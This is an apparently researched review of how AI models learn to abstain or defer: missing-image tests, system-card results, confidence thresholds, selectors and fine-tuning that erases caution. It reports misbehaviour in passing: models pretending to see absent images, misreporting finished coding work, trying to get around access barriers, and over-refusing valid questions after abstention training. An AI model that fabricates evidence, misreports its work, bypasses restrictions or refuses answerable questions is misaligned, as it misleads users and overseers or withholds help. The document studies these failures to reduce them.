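Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, calculate how much a model loses by ignoring images. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best possible average loss for a model that ignores images is higher than for one that uses them by

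H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

The first term is the average uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. Ignoring it then adds 0.69 to the average loss if the two answers are equally common, but only 0.33 if 90% of the answers are "yes". So training only weakly rewards using the image when most answers can be guessed from the question's wording. Training sets also rarely include questions with missing images, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model says in that case.

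### Strict formats and later models

Four months after GPT-5, OpenAI found that a newer model had become much worse at admitting that an image was missing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on several tests:

| Test | GPT-5.1 failures | GPT-5.2 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
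| Broken search tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 put strict format instructions, such as "Only output an integer", ahead of abstaining. A reply like "there is no image" breaks that instruction, so the model may have detected the problem and supplied a number anyway. If so, it could still detect a missing image, and a developer could let it indicate this by also allowing a reply such as "none".

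This can explain only part of the change, though, because failures also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient formats. GPT-5.1 failed equally often under both kinds of format, so a strict format doesn't necessarily prevent abstention. Its failure rate of about 34% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 9%. OpenAI says the later tests measured whether the model attempted an answer, whereas the earlier figure counted replies classified as deceptive.

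The last row of the table shows how an average can hide this kind of failure. Deception in ordinary traffic fell by almost four-fifths even though failures on missing images rose, presumably because few users ask about images they forgot to attach. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated the model's replies to past ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty about 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreported finished work about 30% less often. But the simulation excluded conversations with images, so it could not show whether the missing-image problem remained.

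A model can also improve overall while becoming less likely to ask for missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 96.6% on a set of widely agreed criteria for health conversations, up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2. But it asked users for much less context, which OpenAI lists as a weakness when information may be missing. The dog owner who asks about a dose without giving the animal's weight needs a model that will ask for it.

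GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that resemble the original training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol failed to acknowledge an unavailable search tool ten times as often as Astra when both used the most reasoning. Sol also misreported its coding work four times as often. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on broken tools a year earlier, so we can't learn much about transfer from these results.

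Another of OpenAI's tests is more informative because the company built it after Astra's training ended. The model meets a barrier, such as an error that denies it access, and should not look for a way around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of cases and Astra in 19%. OpenAI had trained Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how to apply its principles, as the first view would recommend. The result suggests that this training carried over to new situations, but the test only measures respect for restrictions, and a model that respects an access error can still invent a birthday it doesn't know.

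OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Anthropic has tested for a related failure, in which a model doesn't notice that something it needs is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, and the other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled blanks. Using separate sets lets Anthropic check whether a model that notices a missing tool also notices a missing file.

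### Training models to decline without evidence

Commercial models differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of any one part of their training. Ahmed and colleagues instead retrained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different combinations of examples. Each question could appear with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray) or a wrong image of a different kind. They trained the model to answer when it had the right image and decline otherwise. The table shows how often each version answered as though a blank or wrong image supported the question, and how often it declined when it had the right image.

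| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Right image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right images and wrong ones of a different kind | 68% | 48% | 8% | 3% |
| Right images and wrong ones of the same kind | 62% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
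| All four types | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91% | 72% | 69% | 0% |

Training only on right images removed nearly all of the original model's caution. Adding blank images fixed this for blank images but did almost nothing for wrong ones. This is strong evidence for the surface-cue view, because a blank image and an unrelated photograph give equally little support for an answer about an X-ray. Practice in declining isn't enough either. The version in the last row learned to give the same refusal when the question was unanswerable, but it usually still answered when the image was blank or wrong.

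Some caution transferred from one kind of wrong image to another. Training on X-rays from the wrong patient helped the model with images that weren't X-rays, and more than the reverse. To reject another patient's X-ray, the model has to compare the image's details with the question, whereas it can reject a street photograph just by noticing that it isn't an X-ray.

The model's caution also transferred well to new subjects. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the training ten times, leaving out a different subject each time, and tested each version on the omitted subject. The average failure rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the version trained on all ten subjects. But the model often failed to apply its caution to a new kind of missing evidence. So even if varied training produces general caution, adding more subjects may not provide the right kind of variety.

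Another result is more favorable to transfer. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred the correct images, a model trained on all four types declined to answer for up to 75% of them, compared with 22% without blur. None of the four types was a blurred image, so the model may have detected that the relevant details were no longer visible. It may also have treated a heavily blurred image as nearly blank.

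The full method, which first trains the model to match questions with images, cut failure rates in all ten open models tested, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The models also declined some questions that came with the right image, and how often they did so varied widely, even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Four runs of Qwen declined between 3.5% and 25% of these valid questions, and one run of another model declined 44%. The runs that made the fewest unsupported claims also declined the most valid questions, so the runs differed partly in how readily they declined questions in general.

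Ahmed and colleagues also tested an instruction to answer directly, which resembles the strict formats that caused trouble for GPT-5.2. The instruction raised the original model's failure rate from 45% to 90%, but the trained model's only from 14% to 16%. Training can therefore help a model keep abstaining under at least some pressure to give a short answer.

A harder case is a real image that doesn't show enough to answer the question. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on such questions, including ones with false premises and vague descriptions. On new questions of the same types, the models' refusal rates rose from 14–35% to 88–95%. But up to 31% of one fine-tuned model's replies combined a refusal with an attempt to answer.

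None of the fine-tuned models refused when asked to explain what was in an image. This rules out blanket refusal, but the test is easy because the request is so different from the training questions. A better test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar question that can be answered from the image.

Suresh and colleagues also changed the instructions given to the original models while keeping the images and questions the same. The models' refusals depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position. For the smallest model, an instruction to check whether the image contained enough evidence raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points. A vaguer instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered" raised the rate by 41 points, although it didn't mention evidence. Moving an instruction from before the question to after it changed whether a model answered in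 14% to 24% of cases. Two models refused less often when the instruction about evidence came last, and the third refused more often.

### From fluent nonsense to unknown facts

Arena's test showed that some commercial models are now good at rejecting fluent nonsense, but this doesn't mean that they can detect when they lack the answer to a meaningful question. Suppose a user asks what torque to use when tightening a quarterly sales forecast. A model can find the fault using information about torque and forecasts. A question about an obscure person's birthday makes sense, so the model has to detect that it lacks the date, and a model that rejects every meaningless question could still fail to do this and guess.

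SimpleQA tests the second ability, because all its questions have answers. The table shows OpenAI's reported results for five reasoning models without web access. The "neither" column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers, and should be mostly abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
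| GPT-5 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

GPT-5 rarely claimed to see a missing chart, but it still answered 40% of the questions about obscure facts wrong and abstained on only about 5%. Whatever it learned from the impossible tasks barely affected its guessing on these questions.

GPT-5 mini was much better at abstaining than o4-mini, the model it replaced. It gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. If o4-mini had abstained on half of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% of all the questions correctly, so GPT-5 mini must have had some ability to tell which facts it knew. OpenAI does not attribute this ability to a particular part of its training. The result therefore shows that a commercial model can learn it, but not that GPT-5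 mini learned it from practice on impossible tasks.

Which GPT-5 model did better depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Under the scoring rule with a confidence target of t, GPT-5 scores 0.55 − 0.95t per question and GPT-5 mini scores 0.22 − 0.48t. GPT-5 mini scores higher when t is above about 0.70, but both scores are then negative, so a system that always abstained would do better than either.

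These questions are hard, and most ChatGPT users have access to web search. In ordinary conversations with search available, OpenAI found that GPT-5 gave 78% fewer replies with a major factual error than o3 did. Much of that improvement may come from looking facts up, which is often more useful than abstaining, so a falling error rate isn't evidence of better abstention. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, but the newer model could be knowing more, searching better or declining more often.

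Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers were right. That may be a reasonable trade when a wrong answer does little harm, as in a trivia game, but not when a pharmacist is checking a dose.

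## Whether refusal and deferral can rely on the signal

If a pharmacist checks only the doses a model declines to give, nobody catches the model's confident mistakes. Safe deferral therefore requires the model's confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. The threshold for deferring also has to stay valid when the questions change, and the model has to stay cautious after developers train it on something else.

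### A deferral example

Suppose a company's assistant receives 1,000 queries a day. A wrong answer costs $20 to put right. A human review costs $4, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. If the assistant has probability p of being right, answering costs 20 × (1 − p) dollars on average, so it should answer only when p is above 0.8. (This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2.)

The company sets its threshold using graded queries about billing. It then starts using the assistant for queries about a new product, where the assistant gives the same spread of confidence scores but is right less often:

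| Confidence | Queries | Right, billing | Right, new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 85% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 200 | 65% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 200 | 40% | 20% |

On billing queries, answering everything would produce 240 errors and cost $4,800, while having people review everything would cost $4,000. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the assistant answers 600 queries and gets 50 wrong ($1,000), and people review the other 400 ($1,600), for a total of $2,600. This saving depends on correct answers tending to get higher scores than wrong ones. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the assistant would be right 76% of the time at every level of confidence, and reviewing everything would be cheapest.

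On the new product, the same threshold lets through 140 errors. They cost $2,800, and the reviews bring the total to $4,400, which is more than reviewing everything would cost. Higher confidence still goes with higher accuracy, and a threshold of 0.9 would reduce the total to $3,600. But the company can't know that this threshold is better until it grades some answers about the new product.

Confidence can also shift downward. If every score on billing queries fell by 0.2 while accuracy stayed the same, all 1,000 queries would go to review. The company would make no errors, but it would pay $4,000 instead of $2,600.

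The reviewer is unlikely to be perfect, especially when it is another model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a chain of models in which each passes its least confident cases to the next. The strongest model goes first, so its hardest cases go to weaker ones. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the first model passed on 20% to 30% of its cases. For another type, any deferral made the results worse.

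Deferral to a stronger model can work well. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered the questions it was confident about and sent the rest to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. Overall accuracy was between 82.4% and 82.8%, compared with 82.6% when the stronger model answered everything. The researchers chose the confidence threshold to limit how often the small model would answer wrongly when the stronger one would have been right.

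Such a system may be detecting which kinds of question are hard rather than what the model knows. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) found no earlier study of model chains that compared the deferral signal with what the question's text alone reveals. The difference may not matter to a company while its queries stay the same, but a rule about which topics are hard is likely to fail when the topics change.

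### Thresholds on new questions

Within a single dataset, setting a threshold is easy. *Knowing When to Quit* used half of the test questions to set thresholds for a desired rate of abstention, and the rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the desired rate on average.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to find answers in passages from SQuAD, then tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news or trivia. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only about 45% of the time on the other questions. A single confidence threshold will therefore be too strict for one group or too loose for the other. Declining every question from a new source would also discard many correct answers, because the model got 40% to 50% of the questions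 right for most of the new sources.

Kamath and colleagues' solution was a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right. It uses the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the answering model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on questions from SQuAD and one other collection, then tested it on a mixture of SQuAD and a third collection to see whether training on one shift helps with another. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of collections.

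| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 48.2% |
| Model's own confidence, after also training the model on the known shift | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known shift | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

Training the calibrator on one shift helped, but it added only 2.4 points to the gain from SQuAD. It helped most when the two new collections were similar, such as two that both used web snippets. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The figures use the threshold that gives 80% accuracy on the test questions, so they measure how well the calibrator ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct. A deployed system would have to choose its threshold in advance.

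Kamath and colleagues also added unanswerable questions to the model's training, which barely changed how well the calibrator ranked right answers above wrong ones. The calibrator, in turn, was poor at identifying unanswerable questions. The researchers conclude that recognizing a question with no answer is a very different task from knowing when to abstain under a shift. BERT is small and old, but this is direct evidence against expecting training on one task to teach the other.

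In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a threshold chosen in advance on newer open models with three to eight billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then judged in a new conversation whether its answer was right. Moon used graded answers to turn each judgment into a probability and released only answers above a confidence target. With probabilities fitted on TriviaQA, questions from PopQA, and a target of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. With the two datasets swapped, it was too cautious. The company's example showed the same two failures.

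A statistical guarantee doesn't solve this problem, because it holds only if new questions come from the same mixture as the sample used to set it. In conformal risk control, a developer grades a sample of answers and picks the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate within a set limit, after allowing for chance. If 30 sampled answers are all correct, the developer can be 90% confident that the error rate is below 7.4%, because a system with a higher rate would get 30 in a row right less than 10% of the time.

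*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard method exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials when the mixture of questions changed. Giving each group of questions its own threshold eliminated the observed violations for two models on one set of exam questions, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of the two models abstained on every question. Per-group thresholds also require the developer to know in advance which groups matter.

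Thresholds sometimes transfer between benchmarks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, and error rates stayed close to their targets. This was a mild shift, since both benchmarks ask for long factual answers. Transfer is harder between tasks that differ in form. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) points to the number of answer options as a difficulty. A top probability of 0.5 is the minimum with two options but quite high with twenty. Changes in the evidence, which *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examines, are discussed below.

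### Training the model or training a selector

A developer can train the answering model to abstain, or leave that model unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. Terven and colleagues tried both approaches with Qwen3-14B on factual questions, without web search.

To train the selector, they had the model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and labeled each answer right or wrong. A second copy of the model, with a small set of added weights, learned to judge each answer "True" or "False". The difference between the logits for these two words, z, gives the estimated probability of a right answer:

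p = 1/(1 + e^(−(αz + β)))

Terven and colleagues fitted α and β on 500 other TriviaQA questions. The system gives an answer if p is above the confidence target and otherwise replies "IDK". They compared it with a simpler filter that uses the original model's "True" or "False" judgment, calibrated in the same way.

The other approach, which had four versions, used reinforcement learning with the reward rule described earlier. The table includes the highest-scoring version. Results are averaged over confidence targets of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning, and results for trained methods are also averaged over three runs. NQ-Open is a collection of questions from web searches.

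| Method | TriviaQA: answered / wrong among answers / score | NQ-Open: answered / wrong among answers / score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 79.4% / 42.9% / −0.141 | 57.1% / 74.1% / −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning, best version | 27.6% / 22.1% / +0.009 | 10.0% / 48.5% / −0.023 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% / 23.0% / +0.024 | 10.7% / 63.6% / −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% / 14.5% / +0.042 | 9.5% / 43.0% / −0.012 |
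| Always abstain | 0% / none / 0 | 0% / none / 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered far more questions than the filter at the stricter target and had a lower error rate at the looser one. At 0.85, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 21% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong, within the 15% that the target allows. At 0.65, both answered about 40%, but the selector's error rate was 16% and the filter's was 23%.

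The selector was also trained on more graded answers than the filter, so Terven and colleagues refitted the filter with the same 8,000 labels, but it did not improve. The selector had therefore learned something new about which answers to trust. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the filter.

Reinforcement learning made the original model much more cautious, but only one of the four versions scored higher on TriviaQA than always abstaining would. The versions differed in how many replies the training compared at once, whether the model was trained on each question under one target or three, and whether the penalty for mistakes depended on the stated target. None of these changes gave a consistent gain across the three runs.

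Making the penalty follow the target did not make the model more responsive to the target either. Raising the target from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the penalty followed the target and by 2.2 points when the penalty was fixed. One possible reason is that raising the target lowers the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same amount, so it changes how sampled replies compare only when some are answers and some are abstentions.

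The selector learned from 2,000 questions and the reinforcement-learning policy from 504, but the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours and the three selector runs took 1.9. The results favor the selector under these training conditions, but they don't rule out that a policy could do as well with more training.

On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than the filter did, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65, but it scored lower than always abstaining. At a target of 0.65, it could get up to 35% of its answers wrong and still do no worse than always abstaining, but it got 46% wrong. At 0.85, the limit was 15% and it got 34% wrong. As with the company's new product, the ranking was useful, but the threshold no longer corresponded to the same accuracy as on the original data.

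Strict grading may account for some of this loss. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched a reference answer, and a review of 150 replies found 40 right answers that this method had marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed replies brought the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether the true value is positive or negative. The selector may therefore break even on NQ-Open, but there is no good evidence that it does better than abstaining.

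### Training models to fail gracefully

On mathematics problems, Arora and colleagues got much better results with a trained policy. They taught one model five levels of caution by adding a sentence to each problem. Abstaining earns 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the level. At the lowest level, the sentence includes the instruction "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure". At the highest, it is "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." A company could therefore adjust the model's caution to how serious errors are, without retraining it.

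Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed at this. It maximizes the average reward, S + cF, where S is the probability of a right answer, F is the probability of abstaining and c is the reward for abstaining. This can lead to the abstention collapse described earlier. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way with c = 0.4 learned to abstain on every training problem.

Arora and colleagues instead maximize

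(1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E)

where E is the probability of a wrong answer. The slope of ln S is 1/S, so a small increase in S counts for 100 times as much when S is 0.001 as when it is 0.1. This keeps rare successes from disappearing. With the same reward for abstaining, the small model now solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

The new objective does not produce a strict threshold, however. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of solving a problem when it tries. If p is below c, always abstaining maximizes the average reward, whereas trying a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time maximizes the new objective. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.4, that fraction is one third. Actual training departs from this ideal because the first term drops out when none of the sampled replies is right, and the model then learns only to abstain.

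The trained policy also did better than a model that was trained to state its confidence and then had a threshold applied to that confidence. This doesn't contradict the TriviaQA results, because calibration training reduced the comparison model's accuracy, whereas Terven and colleagues' selector leaves the answering model unchanged.

Arora and colleagues then tested the model, which had trained only on mathematics, on AbstentionBench's questions about subjects such as history, medicine and ethics. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). F1 rose from 0.472 with the sentence for c = 0.2 to 0.677 with the sentence for c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. The instructions about caution therefore affected the model's responses to unfamiliar types of question.

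The evidence is less clear on whether the model also abstained on the right questions. About 45% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that abstained on every question would have a precision of 0.45, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.62. This comparison is rough because the reported scores are averages over 20 datasets, but much of the increase could come from simply abstaining more often. However, the benchmark penalizes honest abstention on very hard questions, as described earlier, so the scores would understate the model's judgment.

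Caution can even help a model succeed when mistakes are irreversible. Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. When surviving without finishing earned a partial reward of 0.5, the model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without that reward, it won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Most of the extra mistakes came late in the game, when a risky move was the model's only remaining chance of a reward.

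### Losing abstention in later training

A company may test a model's caution and then fine-tune the model on its own products or records. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that such fine-tuning can remove the caution almost completely. They taught two models new facts, either invented or from news published after the models' original training, and then asked other questions that the models had no way to answer. The table shows how often human judges found that the models acknowledged that they could not answer, with the range over three sets of new facts.

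| Method of adding facts | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Mixing in other data (experience replay) | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (the correct answer is Pope Francis). The original Llama model said it had no information. After full fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died.

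Shen and colleagues trace the loss to changes in the models' internal activity. Before fine-tuning, Llama's hidden states for known facts were clearly separate from those for invented ones, but afterwards they overlapped. The training data may also have taught the models to bluff, because every example paired an unfamiliar question with a confident answer. Models in the TriviaQA experiment described earlier learned to bluff the same way.

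SEAT limits the damage in two ways. It freezes a random 80% of the weights, and it penalizes the model for responding differently than it did before fine-tuning when the subject of a training example is replaced with an invented one. In one test, freezing alone preserved abstention on 81% of questions, the penalty alone on 63%, and both together on 95%. The models still learned the new facts almost perfectly, and in another test they recalled 99% of the familiar facts, so they had not become reluctant to answer in general.

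The method can only preserve caution that a model already has. Its extra training examples and many of the test questions concern invented subjects, so the results provide little evidence about confident errors on familiar subjects. For deferral, this means that a test of abstention applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

### The failures each approach leaves

Retrieval, which gives a model documents to answer from, is a third way to decide when to answer. Each approach leaves a different problem:

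| Approach | Basis for answering | Main remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | The model's own learned decision | Changes in wording or later training can remove its caution |
| Separate selector | An estimated probability above a threshold | The threshold can be wrong for new kinds of question |
| Retrieval | Support in the documents | Related or false passages can look like support |

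A trained policy can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which had not appeared in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, it answered more than 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model follow new thresholds better, but the same request for brevity again raised the share of questions answered to 93%. These results come from one light training method, and a Qwen model trained the same way did better on the new threshold, so other policies may be sturdier. Still, a user who asked a deployed system for a short answer could turn off deferral by accident.

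A selector works outside the conversation, so the user's wording is less likely to affect its decision, and the developer can change its threshold without retraining. It adds a step to every answer and needs graded examples of the kind of questions it will handle. In Moon's test on OLMo 3 with a target of 0.75, an external threshold fitted on 100 graded answers scored lower than always abstaining, while one fitted on 200 scored higher. A company could manage that much grading, provided it repeats the work when its queries change. A selector built from the same model may also share that model's errors about familiar subjects, and more grading would not necessarily fix them.

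Retrieval can supply the missing knowledge, which neither of the other approaches does, but the model still has to judge whether a document supports an answer. *CLADE* (2026) gave models pages that identified only the broader category of an answer, much like writing "an antibiotic" instead of the drug's name. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page contained nothing relevant, but on 55.3% when it gave the category. Across the three models of this size, 46% to 59% of the answers based on category-only pages were right, compared with 84% to 95% when the page named the answer.

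A false passage is even harder to handle because it appears to give the model the support it needs to answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* creates such passages by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and finds that instructions to abstain don't reliably protect small models. Checking several independent sources might expose the error, but the model can't detect it from the passage alone unless it has already learned something that contradicts the passage.

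Developers can combine retrieval with abstention training, but the model may then decline more questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align, a method that teaches models to abstain when the retrieved documents don't state the answer. The three-billion-parameter version abstained on 89.3% of the questions it should have declined, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The original model, given the same instructions without the training, abstained on 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Trust-Align because *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's memory, which Trust-Align teaches models not to use. The trained version could still be the better choice for a company if human review costs much less than errors, but its reviewers would handle more than half of the questions that the documents or the model's memory could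 have answered.
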